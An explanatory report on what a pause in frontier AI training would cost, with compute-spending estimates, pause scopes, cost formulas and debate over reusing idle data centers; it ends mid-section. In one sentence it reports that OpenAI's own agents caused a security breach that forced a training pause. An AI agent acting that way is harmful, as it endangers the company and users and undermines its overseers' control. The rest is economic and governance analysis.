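# What a pause in frontier AI training would cost, with data centers idle or put to other work

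## What a training pause stops and how to count its cost

A training pause is a halt to some or all training of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train these models on very large collections of specialized chips, which they own or rent under long contracts. If one of these companies stopped training tomorrow, it would still have to make its loan or rent payments, pay for the power its utility has reserved, and pay its engineers. How much would it lose each month, and how much could it earn back by using the chips for other work?

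Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute (computing capacity) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $3.3 billion a month, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training accounts for only part of this spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Even if research and development accounted for barely more than half of the bill, it would have cost more than $740 million a month.

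In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A full stop to training is therefore more drastic than what he proposes, and presumably more expensive.

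### The machines and their two jobs

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a large number of accelerators, often many thousands, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job.

A training pause stops the process of adjusting a model's parameters, the very long list of numbers that make up the model. In rough outline, a cluster runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output fell from the target, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Each chip handles a share of the work and has to pool its results with the others at every step, so training needs a fast network.

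*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it scores, which teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Before that run, developers conduct experiments, many of them unsuccessful, and generate training data. The compute used for all of this is the developer's research compute.

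The other job is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Its parameters no longer change. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips than a training run does, so a company can divide its inference among many separate groups of machines.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same accelerators can do either. A company with customers and researchers has good reason to keep one pool of machines for both, because customers send fewer requests at night and research can use the idle machines. Reinforcement learning mixes the two even more closely. While a model is attempting a task, the machines are doing inference, and only the adjustment afterwards is training in the narrow sense. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal to slow AI development by moving compute from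 research to customers, therefore counts these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the coding agents that a company's own staff use. An inspector who saw that a rack of chips was running a model would also have to know what the work was for to tell whether a pause was in force.

### Three scopes of pause

"Pause" can mean very different things, and the cost depends heavily on which one a speaker has in mind.

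1. **Scope 1:** one developer suspends its largest training runs. Its rivals carry on, and so does the rest of its own business.
2. **Scope 2:** all frontier developers stop research training but may go on running the models they already have.
3. **Scope 3:** operators switch off all large AI data centers, whatever the machines inside were doing.

A Scope 1 pause has already happened in some form. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach caused by the company's own agents had forced it to pause model training. Such a pause may leave the developer's smaller experiments running, and would then free only part of the research compute.

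Scope 2 covers experiments and RL as well as the final runs, so it frees far more compute, but it also requires a rule for what counts as research. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also has safety benefits. That includes training, data generation, experiments to improve algorithms, and the internal inference that supports them. They concede that this category is hard to define precisely. Their proposal stops short of scope 2. In an example with invented figures, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. The example illustrates the kind of reallocation that scope 2 would permit, in which the machines keep running but do different work.

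Under scope 3, data centers could not switch to other work, and the pause would extend well beyond the companies that train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so others were using most of the machines that scope 3 would idle.

### The monthly bill

For a pause of any scope, the sum to work out is this:

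*Net monthly cost = carrying cost of the freed capacity − avoidable costs − net earnings from other work*

Freed capacity means the machines whose work the pause stops. If a developer used half of its cluster to serve customers before the pause and continues to, that half is not counted.

The carrying cost is the monthly cost of keeping the freed capacity ready to run, whether or not anyone uses it. For a company that rents, most of this is the rent. An owner has to count a monthly share of the purchase price, plus interest, even though no invoice arrives. The carrying cost also includes buildings, power, maintenance and the staff who keep the machines running.

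Avoidable costs are those that stop when a developer switches off its machines, such as electricity. A developer that expects to resume within days might leave everything on and avoid none of these costs.

Net earnings from other work are the revenue the freed machines bring in, minus any extra costs of using them for that work. The developer might use them to serve more of its own customers or rent them to another company, as some AI developers already do with capacity they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. The carrying cost already includes electricity for machines put to other work, so that electricity should not be subtracted from the earnings again. It also can't be counted as an avoided cost, because the machines are still drawing power.

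Dividing net earnings by the carrying cost gives the recovery rate, the share of the carrying cost that other work pays for.

In an example with invented round numbers, a pause frees machines with a carrying cost of $100 million a month. In the first case, the developer switches them all off, which saves $10 million of that cost. In the second, it switches off half and uses the other half to serve customers, which brings in $45 million and adds $5 million in sales and support costs. In the third, it uses all of them to serve customers but has to cut its prices to find enough buyers, so it brings in much less than twice the $45 million.

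| $ million a month | All off | Half serving customers, half off | All serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying cost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoidable costs | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Net earnings from other work | 0 | 40 | 65 |
| **Net monthly cost** | **90** | **55** | **35** |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 40% | 65% |

If *C* is the carrying cost, *A* the avoidable costs and *r* the recovery rate, the formula becomes *C*(1 − *r*) − *A*. In this example, avoidable costs are never more than a tenth of the bill, while the recovery rate changes the bill by tens of millions of dollars. The recovery rate could in principle exceed 100%, which would mean that the replacement work more than paid for the machines.

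### What the pause itself destroys

Some of these costs should not be attributed to the pause, because the developer would have had to pay them anyway. Suppose the developer in the example bought its chips last year for $3 billion. Apart from what the chips would now sell for second-hand, that money is a sunk cost, meaning the developer cannot recover it whether it trains a new model this month or leaves the chips idle. The same is true of rent under a contract that the developer cannot cancel.

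What a decision costs is the difference between what happens if one takes it and what happens if one does not. Let *V* be what a month of training is worth to the developer and *W* the net earnings from other work. If the developer trains, it gets *V* and pays *C*. If it pauses, it gets *W* and pays *C* − *A*. Subtract one outcome from the other and the loss is:

*Cost caused by the pause = V − W − A*

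The carrying cost cancels out, which leaves an opportunity cost. This is the value of the training the developer gives up, minus the value of any work the machines do instead and the savings on electricity and similar expenses.

The carrying cost is useful mainly because nobody can look up *V*, which depends on how good the next model would have been, how much customers would have paid for it, and what rivals would have released in the meantime. A developer can estimate the cost of holding a cluster fairly well from invoices and contracts. The two measures agree when *V* equals *C*, that is, when training is worth just what the capacity costs. In the middle column of the table, where other work brings in $40 million and the developer avoids $5 million in expenses, both would then give $55 million. If a month of training were worth $150 million, the pause would cost $105 million, and the carrying-cost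 method would understate the loss by nearly half. If training were worth only $60 million, the actual loss would be $15 million.

It is debatable which of these is closer to the truth. A company that signs for a cluster presumably expects to get at least its money's worth, which suggests that *V* was no lower than *C* at signing. But expectations can be wrong, and once the contract binds, the company will keep training as long as this beats the alternatives. In the example, the best alternative is to move all the machines to serving customers, which brings in $65 million, so the company would keep training for any *V* above that, even if *V* were well below the $100 million that the capacity costs. A busy training cluster is therefore weak evidence that the training is worth its full cost. The carrying cost is best read as a measure of the resources left unused or put to a less valuable use.

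Accelerator time that goes unused during a pause is lost for good, but the training itself can often be done later. If a developer resumes after three months and produces much the same model, it has lost three months of having that model and possibly a lead over its rivals. For a short pause, *V* may therefore be mostly the cost of delay.

### Whose cost it is

So far the losses have been the developer's own, but the cost to society can be quite different. Rent is the clearest reason. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs from other companies. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $45 billion through May 2029 for capacity in its Colossus data centers, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If Anthropic left those machines idle and kept paying, it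 would get nothing for the rent, but SpaceX would still receive the income. Economists call such a payment a transfer because it moves money from one party to another without using anything up. Society would lose the work the machines could have done, less the electricity and upkeep saved.

Cancelling the lease would shift some of the loss from Anthropic to SpaceX, but the chips would still sit idle until another tenant arrived. An estimate of the cost to the whole industry must therefore count each machine once. Adding the developer's rent to the landlord's depreciation on the same chips would count their cost twice.

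Competition also widens the gap between private and social cost. Part of a new model's value to its developer comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Under scope 1, the paused developer loses those customers to rivals, so much of its loss is again someone else's income. It is still a loss to the developer, and Nolan's sources said fear of it is why no company can credibly slow down alone. Under scope 2, the rivals have stopped too, so this part of the private cost largely disappears, except where developers outside the agreement keep training.

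The value of training to society also includes effects that appear in nobody's accounts. Users may get more from a better model than they pay for it. But training also carries the dangers that led the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* to ask for a way to slow down, above all that AI systems will improve faster than people can understand or control them. A developer bears only a small part of that risk. Someone who thinks it grave enough will put the social value of the next training run below zero and consider idle machines the lesser harm.

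## Three views of what a pause would cost

People who disagree about the cost of a training pause mostly disagree about two quantities in the formula *V − W − A*: what a month of training is worth (*V*) and what the machines would earn from other work (*W*). Those who expect ruin think training is worth a great deal and the machines would stand idle. Others expect the machines to be earning money from other work before long, so that *W* offsets much of the loss. A third view is that the developers would be better off if they all stopped, because much of what each gains from training comes at the others' expense.

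### Idle machines would be ruinously expensive

An AI data center costs nearly as much to keep idle as to run. According to *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026), 87% of the full cost of inference stays the same however much work the machines do. If training clusters are similar, a developer that switched them all off would save at most 13% of their full cost.

In a September 2026 essay, Dean Lee estimates that 50,000 idle chips would cost $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day, assuming that each chip costs $35,000 and lasts 36 to 48 months. On those assumptions, the chips cost $1.75 billion in total, which is $1.6 million a day ($49 million a month) over 36 months or $1.2 million a day ($36 million a month) over 48. Lee's range is a little too narrow, but it is about the right size.

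This figure includes only the purchase price of the chips. Adding the network, buildings, power, interest and staff would raise it. Subtracting the chips' resale value, the electricity saved and any income the chips might bring in would lower it. Like any carrying cost, it is also the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The calculation makes the view clear, but it is not evidence of what a pause would cost.

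Two studies of new data centers offer better-grounded measures of lost time. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared ways of supplying new sites with electricity. Some of these take years longer to build than others, so the researchers needed a price for the months in which chips could not run. They called it the value of lost compute:

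*Value of lost compute = idle hours × number of chips × spot price*

Newkirk and colleagues value lost compute at the spot price, the going rate for renting a chip by the hour. They used $2.40 for Nvidia's H100, so an idle site with 100,000 of these chips loses $240,000 an hour, or about $175 million a month. For Lee's 50,000 chips, the loss would be $2.9 million a day, about twice Lee's own figure. They treat the spot price as a minimum, reasoning that a company unable to get $2.40 of value from an hour of chip time should rent the chip to someone who can. They think frontier training is probably worth substantially more. Once they counted lost compute, one type of off-grid solar plant became the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, although its electricity was rarely the cheapest.

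*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides the other measure with a financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center. Opening a year late reduces the site's value by $543 million, or about 5.5%, while doubling its electricity price reduces it by $441 million. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the year's delay costs about $450 million a month. A three-month delay costs the site $178 million, or about $590 million per gigawatt per month. Much of that difference is an artifact of discounting cash flows by whole years, which makes a delay look cheaper than it should when it pushes the chip purchase into the next year.

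The other estimates can also be scaled to one gigawatt for comparison. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that 100,000 H100s need about 131 megawatts, so a gigawatt would power roughly 760,000. The first two rows below use that ratio, while the others assume Nvidia's newer GB200 chip.

| Measure | $ million per gigawatt per month |
|---|---|
| Purchase price of the chips, spread over 36 to 48 months | 560–740 |
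| Rent the idle chips could have earned at $2.40 an hour | 1,340 |
| Value lost by opening a site one year late | 450 |
| Value lost by opening a site three months late | 590 |
| Revenue of a new site at full capacity | almost 2,000 |

Both studies concern sites that are not yet operating, and a paused cluster is in a worse position. The owner of a delayed site still collects its revenue, but later, and may not have paid for the chips yet, since they usually arrive near the end of construction. In a pause, the chips are already installed and aging, and the developer cannot sell the lost month afterwards. The last row is therefore a closer guide than the two delay rows to what an operating site gives up, before any savings on power.

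But rental prices are weak evidence that a pause would be ruinous. An idle chip forgoes $2.40 an hour only if somebody would pay $2.40 to use it, and in that case the developer can rent it out. The money is lost only if something prevents the developer from doing so. Under scope 3, operators switch off all large AI data centers, so the chips can't be rented out. Under scope 2, where all frontier developers stop research but may run existing models, so many machines might come onto the market at once that the rent collapses. The developers would still owe their full bills, but an idle hour would be worth much less than $2.40.

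A stronger argument is that the losses from missed training compound. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer that has more compute sooner gets better models, which bring in customers and help its staff build the next generation. A month of training could then be worth far more than the rent on the machines. That value is hard to estimate, and the argument applies mainly to scope 1, where one developer stops and its rivals don't.

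*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that a developer whose compute keeps growing during a pause can make up some of the lost time, because it resumes with more machines than it had before and passes later milestones faster. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a scenario in which 18 months of research at full speed take AI from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so the research done by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. A three-month pause at the start delays the end by only about five weeks, because the larger stock of machines later gets through the missed work quickly. The same pause after a year delays the end by about nine weeks. To catch up like this, though, the developer has to keep adding machines that it may not yet use for training, which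 raises its monthly bill.

### The machines would find other work

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for a slowdown in which data centers keep running. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its Plan A, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

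*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how this would work. The two countries move their chips into licensed data centers that each other's auditors can inspect. Existing companies keep training models there, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Companies may use and sell the permitted models throughout. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes the arrangement as constraining new training while leaving existing systems available for inference, products and safety work. Plan A is therefore milder than scope 2 for most of the period, and it never leaves the world's data centers idle.

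Data centers might have enough other work during a pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report his view that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy on the scale of the internet over 20 years. A columnist at Semafor wrote that current models could drive years of growth and that achieving the benefits would take more data-center capacity. If both are right, there is more useful work than current machines can handle, and a pause would let developers serve customers they now have to turn away or ration.

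Plan A's Economics Supplement goes much further, forecasting double-digit and even triple-digit annual growth. In its scenario, the yearly dividend governments pay every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But these forecasts assume AI systems as good as top human experts, so they are a poor guide to what a paused cluster could earn next month by running the models now on sale. Even the more modest claim about today's models covers 20 years, whereas a chip with the lifetime Lee assumes has to earn back its price in three or four.

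Kokotajlo also suggests a rule that could apply sooner, requiring developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Serving customers accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill, so to comply without buying or giving up machines, the company would have to provide customers with at least 2.4 times as much compute as it does now. That is a large amount to sell quickly, and rivals under the same rule would be trying to do the same.

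Checking that machines do only permitted work would add little to the cost. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Kokotajlo would also like engineers to develop kits that restrict existing machines to inference. If the deal broke down, he wants countries to destroy the data centers built since the deal began, because otherwise they would resume their race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. This condition could prove more expensive, since lenders would presumably charge for the risk.

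Stricter proposals also leave room for inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Since the treaty might last for decades, many of today's chips would spend the rest of their working lives running existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that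 the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban all new models and even dissolve the companies that make them, but did not object to keeping widely deployed models in service. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors faster innovation, is at the other end of the debate. In August 2026 it proposed that "pacing" should mean moving compute and staff from the riskiest research to inference, new applications or safety work. IFP objects to a ban on new data centers because it would rule out these other uses as well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI already shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training. Safety work may be valuable, but it does not bring in revenue.

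Proposals like these show what a pause would allow, but not that customers would pay for it. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes "a single, fungible pool" of compute that it can direct to research or customers, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But it also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit them. Gan leaves the question open and calculates two extreme cases, one in which all the compute released from research serves customers at once and one in which none of it does.

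Machines that move to inference will probably also be in use for fewer hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are in use almost all the time during training, but less than 70% of the time once they switch to inference. This is partly because customers' demand rises and falls, so operators have to keep machines in reserve for the peaks. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* puts inference 40 percentage points below its potential and attributes 25 of those points to such reserves and to gaps in scheduling. Customers whose demand peaks at different times could recover some of this capacity by sharing machines. But sharing would also let operators meet more demand with the machines they already have, so a developer with freed capacity to sell would find fewer buyers.

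### Stopping would relieve the developers

Developers may be spending so much to keep up with one another that they would all gain by stopping. Hsiao (2026) raised this possibility in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, published in the trade publication DIGITIMES. Developers have to pay for one research cycle after another while also securing infrastructure to serve fast-growing demand, and a coordinated slowdown could give them some financial relief. Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure motivated the recent calls for a slowdown. A slowdown could still provide that relief whatever the motive.

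The argument depends on coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each own machines that could earn $65 million a month from other work. A developer that trains on its machines gives up that income but gains $40 million a month in new business and takes another $50 million from its rival. If both train, the amounts they take from each other cancel out, and each makes $40 million. If both pause, each makes $65 million. If only one pauses, it makes $15 million and its rival makes $90 million. Whatever the other does, each developer makes more by training, so both train, and each makes $25 million a month less than if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a company might welcome a scope 2 pause that it would never begin alone.

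The argument is weakest in its assumptions about prices and new business. Both developers pay for their machines in every case, so the gain from a pause comes entirely from the other work. If both move their machines to the same customers and the price falls until each earns less than $40 million, the pause leaves them worse off. They are also worse off if training brings in much more new business than the example assumes, for instance because each new model can do jobs that no earlier one could.

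Over a longer period, developers could save on the machines themselves by letting leases run out and ordering fewer chips, and they have plenty of planned spending to cut. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July 2026 presentation to investors put OpenAI's compute plans at $856 billion and its projected cash burn at $278 billion. A pause of a few months would leave most commitments of this size unchanged, but one that lasted for years, and that developers expected to last, might change what they commit to.

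### The facts in dispute

All of these arguments depend on facts about the machines and the market, starting with how much capacity a pause would free. Gan finds that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts was for uses other than serving paying customers. Even a scope 2 pause would not free all of that compute, since safety work and some internal use could continue. Cost estimates will differ greatly depending on whether people assume that a pause would idle the whole research budget or cancel a single run, even if they agree on everything else.

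The cost of a pause also depends on how quickly chips lose value, which on Lee's assumptions is between 2% and 3% of their purchase price every month. The loss from a short pause is smaller if chips can earn good rents for longer than four years, and larger if better chips soon make them obsolete. In the second case, waiting for the pause to end becomes a poor plan.

Another dispute is over which bills a developer can avoid, which depends on how long the pause has lasted. In the first month the developer may save little besides electricity, so the risk of paying and getting nothing in return is greatest then. Smaller orders and expired leases lower its bills later, perhaps too late for a company that has run out of cash.

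The income from other work depends on how many developers pause at once. A single developer with spare machines can sell time on them at close to the market price. If all frontier developers have spare machines to sell time on, the spot price may fall below its level before the pause, and each developer's own estimate of *W* may be much too high. A shortage of inference capacity would limit the fall in price, but only until the freed machines ended the shortage.

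Nobody can be sure that revenue would survive without new models. The hopes of reuse and relief both depend on it, since machines moved to inference are worth little if customers lose interest in the models they run. A scope 2 pause protects developers from one another's new models but not from cheap imitations of the old ones. Plan A would deliberately increase this competition. It requires developers to publish how they train their models and lets other companies catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that AI would then more or less become a commodity, with many equivalent products. Customers would benefit from lower prices, and the machines might be busier than ever, but the companies renting them could still struggle to cover the rent.

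## How much computing capacity a pause would free

The cost of a pause and the income from putting data centers to other work both depend on how many machines the pause takes off training. Researchers usually count those machines in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the machines' combined rated speed.

### The developers' share of the world's AI compute

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that the machines OpenAI added each year were the same mix of models that Nvidia was selling at about that time. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate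 calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the hourly price of a rented chip gives 1.64 million.

The world total is less certain because some of the chips sold are always in storage or waiting for installation. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to go into service, and about 12 million if it takes six. On these estimates, OpenAI had between 11% and 15% of the running total, in line with the 10% to 15% that Epoch AI published.

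Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, gives estimates for the five leading developers.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

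The medians add up to 6.1 million machines, which is 38% of the world's running machines if there were 16 million and 51% if there were 12 million. The 51% is too high, because if slower installation had left only 12 million running, Google and Meta would also have had fewer running than estimated, as their estimates start from the chips they bought. The newer estimates fit Epoch AI's judgment in May that the five together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to recommending posts and advertisements, running models from smaller developers, and work in fields such as video, biology and robotics.

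Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Those for SpaceXAI and OpenAI rest largely on the companies' statements about their data centers. Anthropic's starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the roughly 3.4 million H100 equivalents that Google had running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, and it thinks the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

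OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then. In May, Epoch AI expected the two companies' computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026 while the world's tripled. At those rates, OpenAI would finish the year with 13% to 20% of the world's computing power. In his introduction to the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects the two to outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from using them. If so, a scope 2 pause would take a larger share of the world's machines off their current work with each year it was delayed.

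### How developers divide compute between research and customers

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion on compute, a little under half of the $34 billion in total spending reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Spending on research compute rose to about $8 billion, but this was only about half of the compute total, as OpenAI was also serving around a billion users.

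Anthropic has kept more of its compute for research than OpenAI has. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research took 60%. Anthropic's revenue then grew several times over, but customers did not crowd out research the way they had at OpenAI. Downing reported that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is therefore an unreliable guide to its current split. Patel expects compute to shift from inference towards training over the next few years, as AI systems get closer to improving themselves.

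The evidence for Google is only indirect. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for AI research and development. Epoch AI infers from this that DeepMind was using about a million H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025, or about 60% of DeepMind's estimated total. But the category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave little compute for the rest of Google after accounting for DeepMind's consumer products.

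Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in court testimony, which is about $4.2 billion a month. That may already be too low, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes spending that accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Brockman's figure is not broken down by use, so the plausible range for research's share has to come from earlier years, from half in 2025 to 74% in 2024. The upper figure is close to Gan's finding that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

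### Why final training runs use so little of it

Most research compute goes to the experiments and data generation that precede a final training run, and to models that the developer never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research compute spending that goes to final runs. It covers OpenAI in 2024 and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

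| Developer | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies seldom publish the cost of a run, so for the Chinese developers Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of operations:

*Cost of a run = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour*

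Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, which Denain and Wu assume to be 15% to 35% in pretraining. MiniMax's high percentage depends heavily on one video generator, which accounts for about 40% of its final-run spending. That model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. A developer that follows others might also need fewer experiments, because it can see what has already worked. Denain and Wu considered this explanation for MiniMax, but it does not fit Z.ai, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

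Figures for Meta, a larger developer, provide a rough check. The biggest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 248,000 H100 equivalents for frontier AI work at the end of 2024, so the run used roughly 13% of that capacity.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A ban on runs above that size would have allowed those models. By the formula, 10^26 operations take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million on the chip that Denain and Wu assume, at 25% utilization and $2 an hour. Anthropic spent more than 40 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. RL would make the run more expensive because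 it uses chips less efficiently, and newer chips would make it cheaper, but neither is likely to change this comparison much.

A ban on final runs alone might not free even the tenth or so of research compute that they use. Developers usually have more ideas than they can test, so they could simply fill the machines with experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

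*(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If final runs take 9.6% of research compute, a ban on them moves all of that compute to experiments, and only experiments count towards software progress, then software progress would speed up by about 5%. Developers could not use what they learned in a new model until the ban ended, but they would keep using all their machines in the meantime. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict research compute as a whole. Under such a rule, the restricted machines would have to be used outside research or left idle.

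### Work that is partly training and partly inference

A rule against research training has to define training, which is difficult because so much of reinforcement learning (RL) is inference. A model learning to repair software writes many attempted repairs, some of them very long, between updates to its parameters, and the machines do the same thing when a customer asks for a repair. Denain and Wu call RL "inference-heavy" and therefore assume a lower utilization for it than for pretraining.

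How much reinforcement learning (RL) capacity a pause frees depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 100 machines doing RL, 80 generate attempts at tasks and 20 update the model's parameters. A rule that prohibits only parameter updates would free the 20, and the developer could keep the other 80 running and store the successful attempts as training data for when the pause ends. A rule that prohibits the whole cycle would free all 100.

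The same problem arises with synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Denain and Wu count its production as research, and a pause agreement could classify it the same way when a developer makes the data for itself. That classification is harder to apply when the data comes from ordinary use of a model. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. If a pause moved machines from research to serving customers, some customers, including developers outside the agreement, could collect data this way.

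A developer's own researchers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Dean and Larsen would count this use as research compute when it helps to make models more capable. But under a rule that covers only training, the agents could keep running, and a developer whose training clusters had stopped might well give them more machines.

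Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how developers allocate their compute. In the company's own snapshot of one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of research compute and research driven by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Exempting safety work from a pause would therefore reduce the freed capacity only slightly, as long as developers did not start describing more of their research as safety work.

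### The freed compute in dollars a month

These figures give a rough estimate of what the freed machines cost. OpenAI's compute budget is $4.2 billion a month on Brockman's figure. Anthropic's was about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute at 58% of that quarter's revenue, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the revenue as $16.8 billion, so compute cost about $9.7 billion over the three months.

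The low case assumes that research takes 50% of each developer's compute and that final training runs take 9.6% of that research compute. The high case assumes 74% and 22.6%. Scope 1 frees only the compute that one developer uses for final training runs. Scope 2 frees all research compute at all five developers, with no exemptions.

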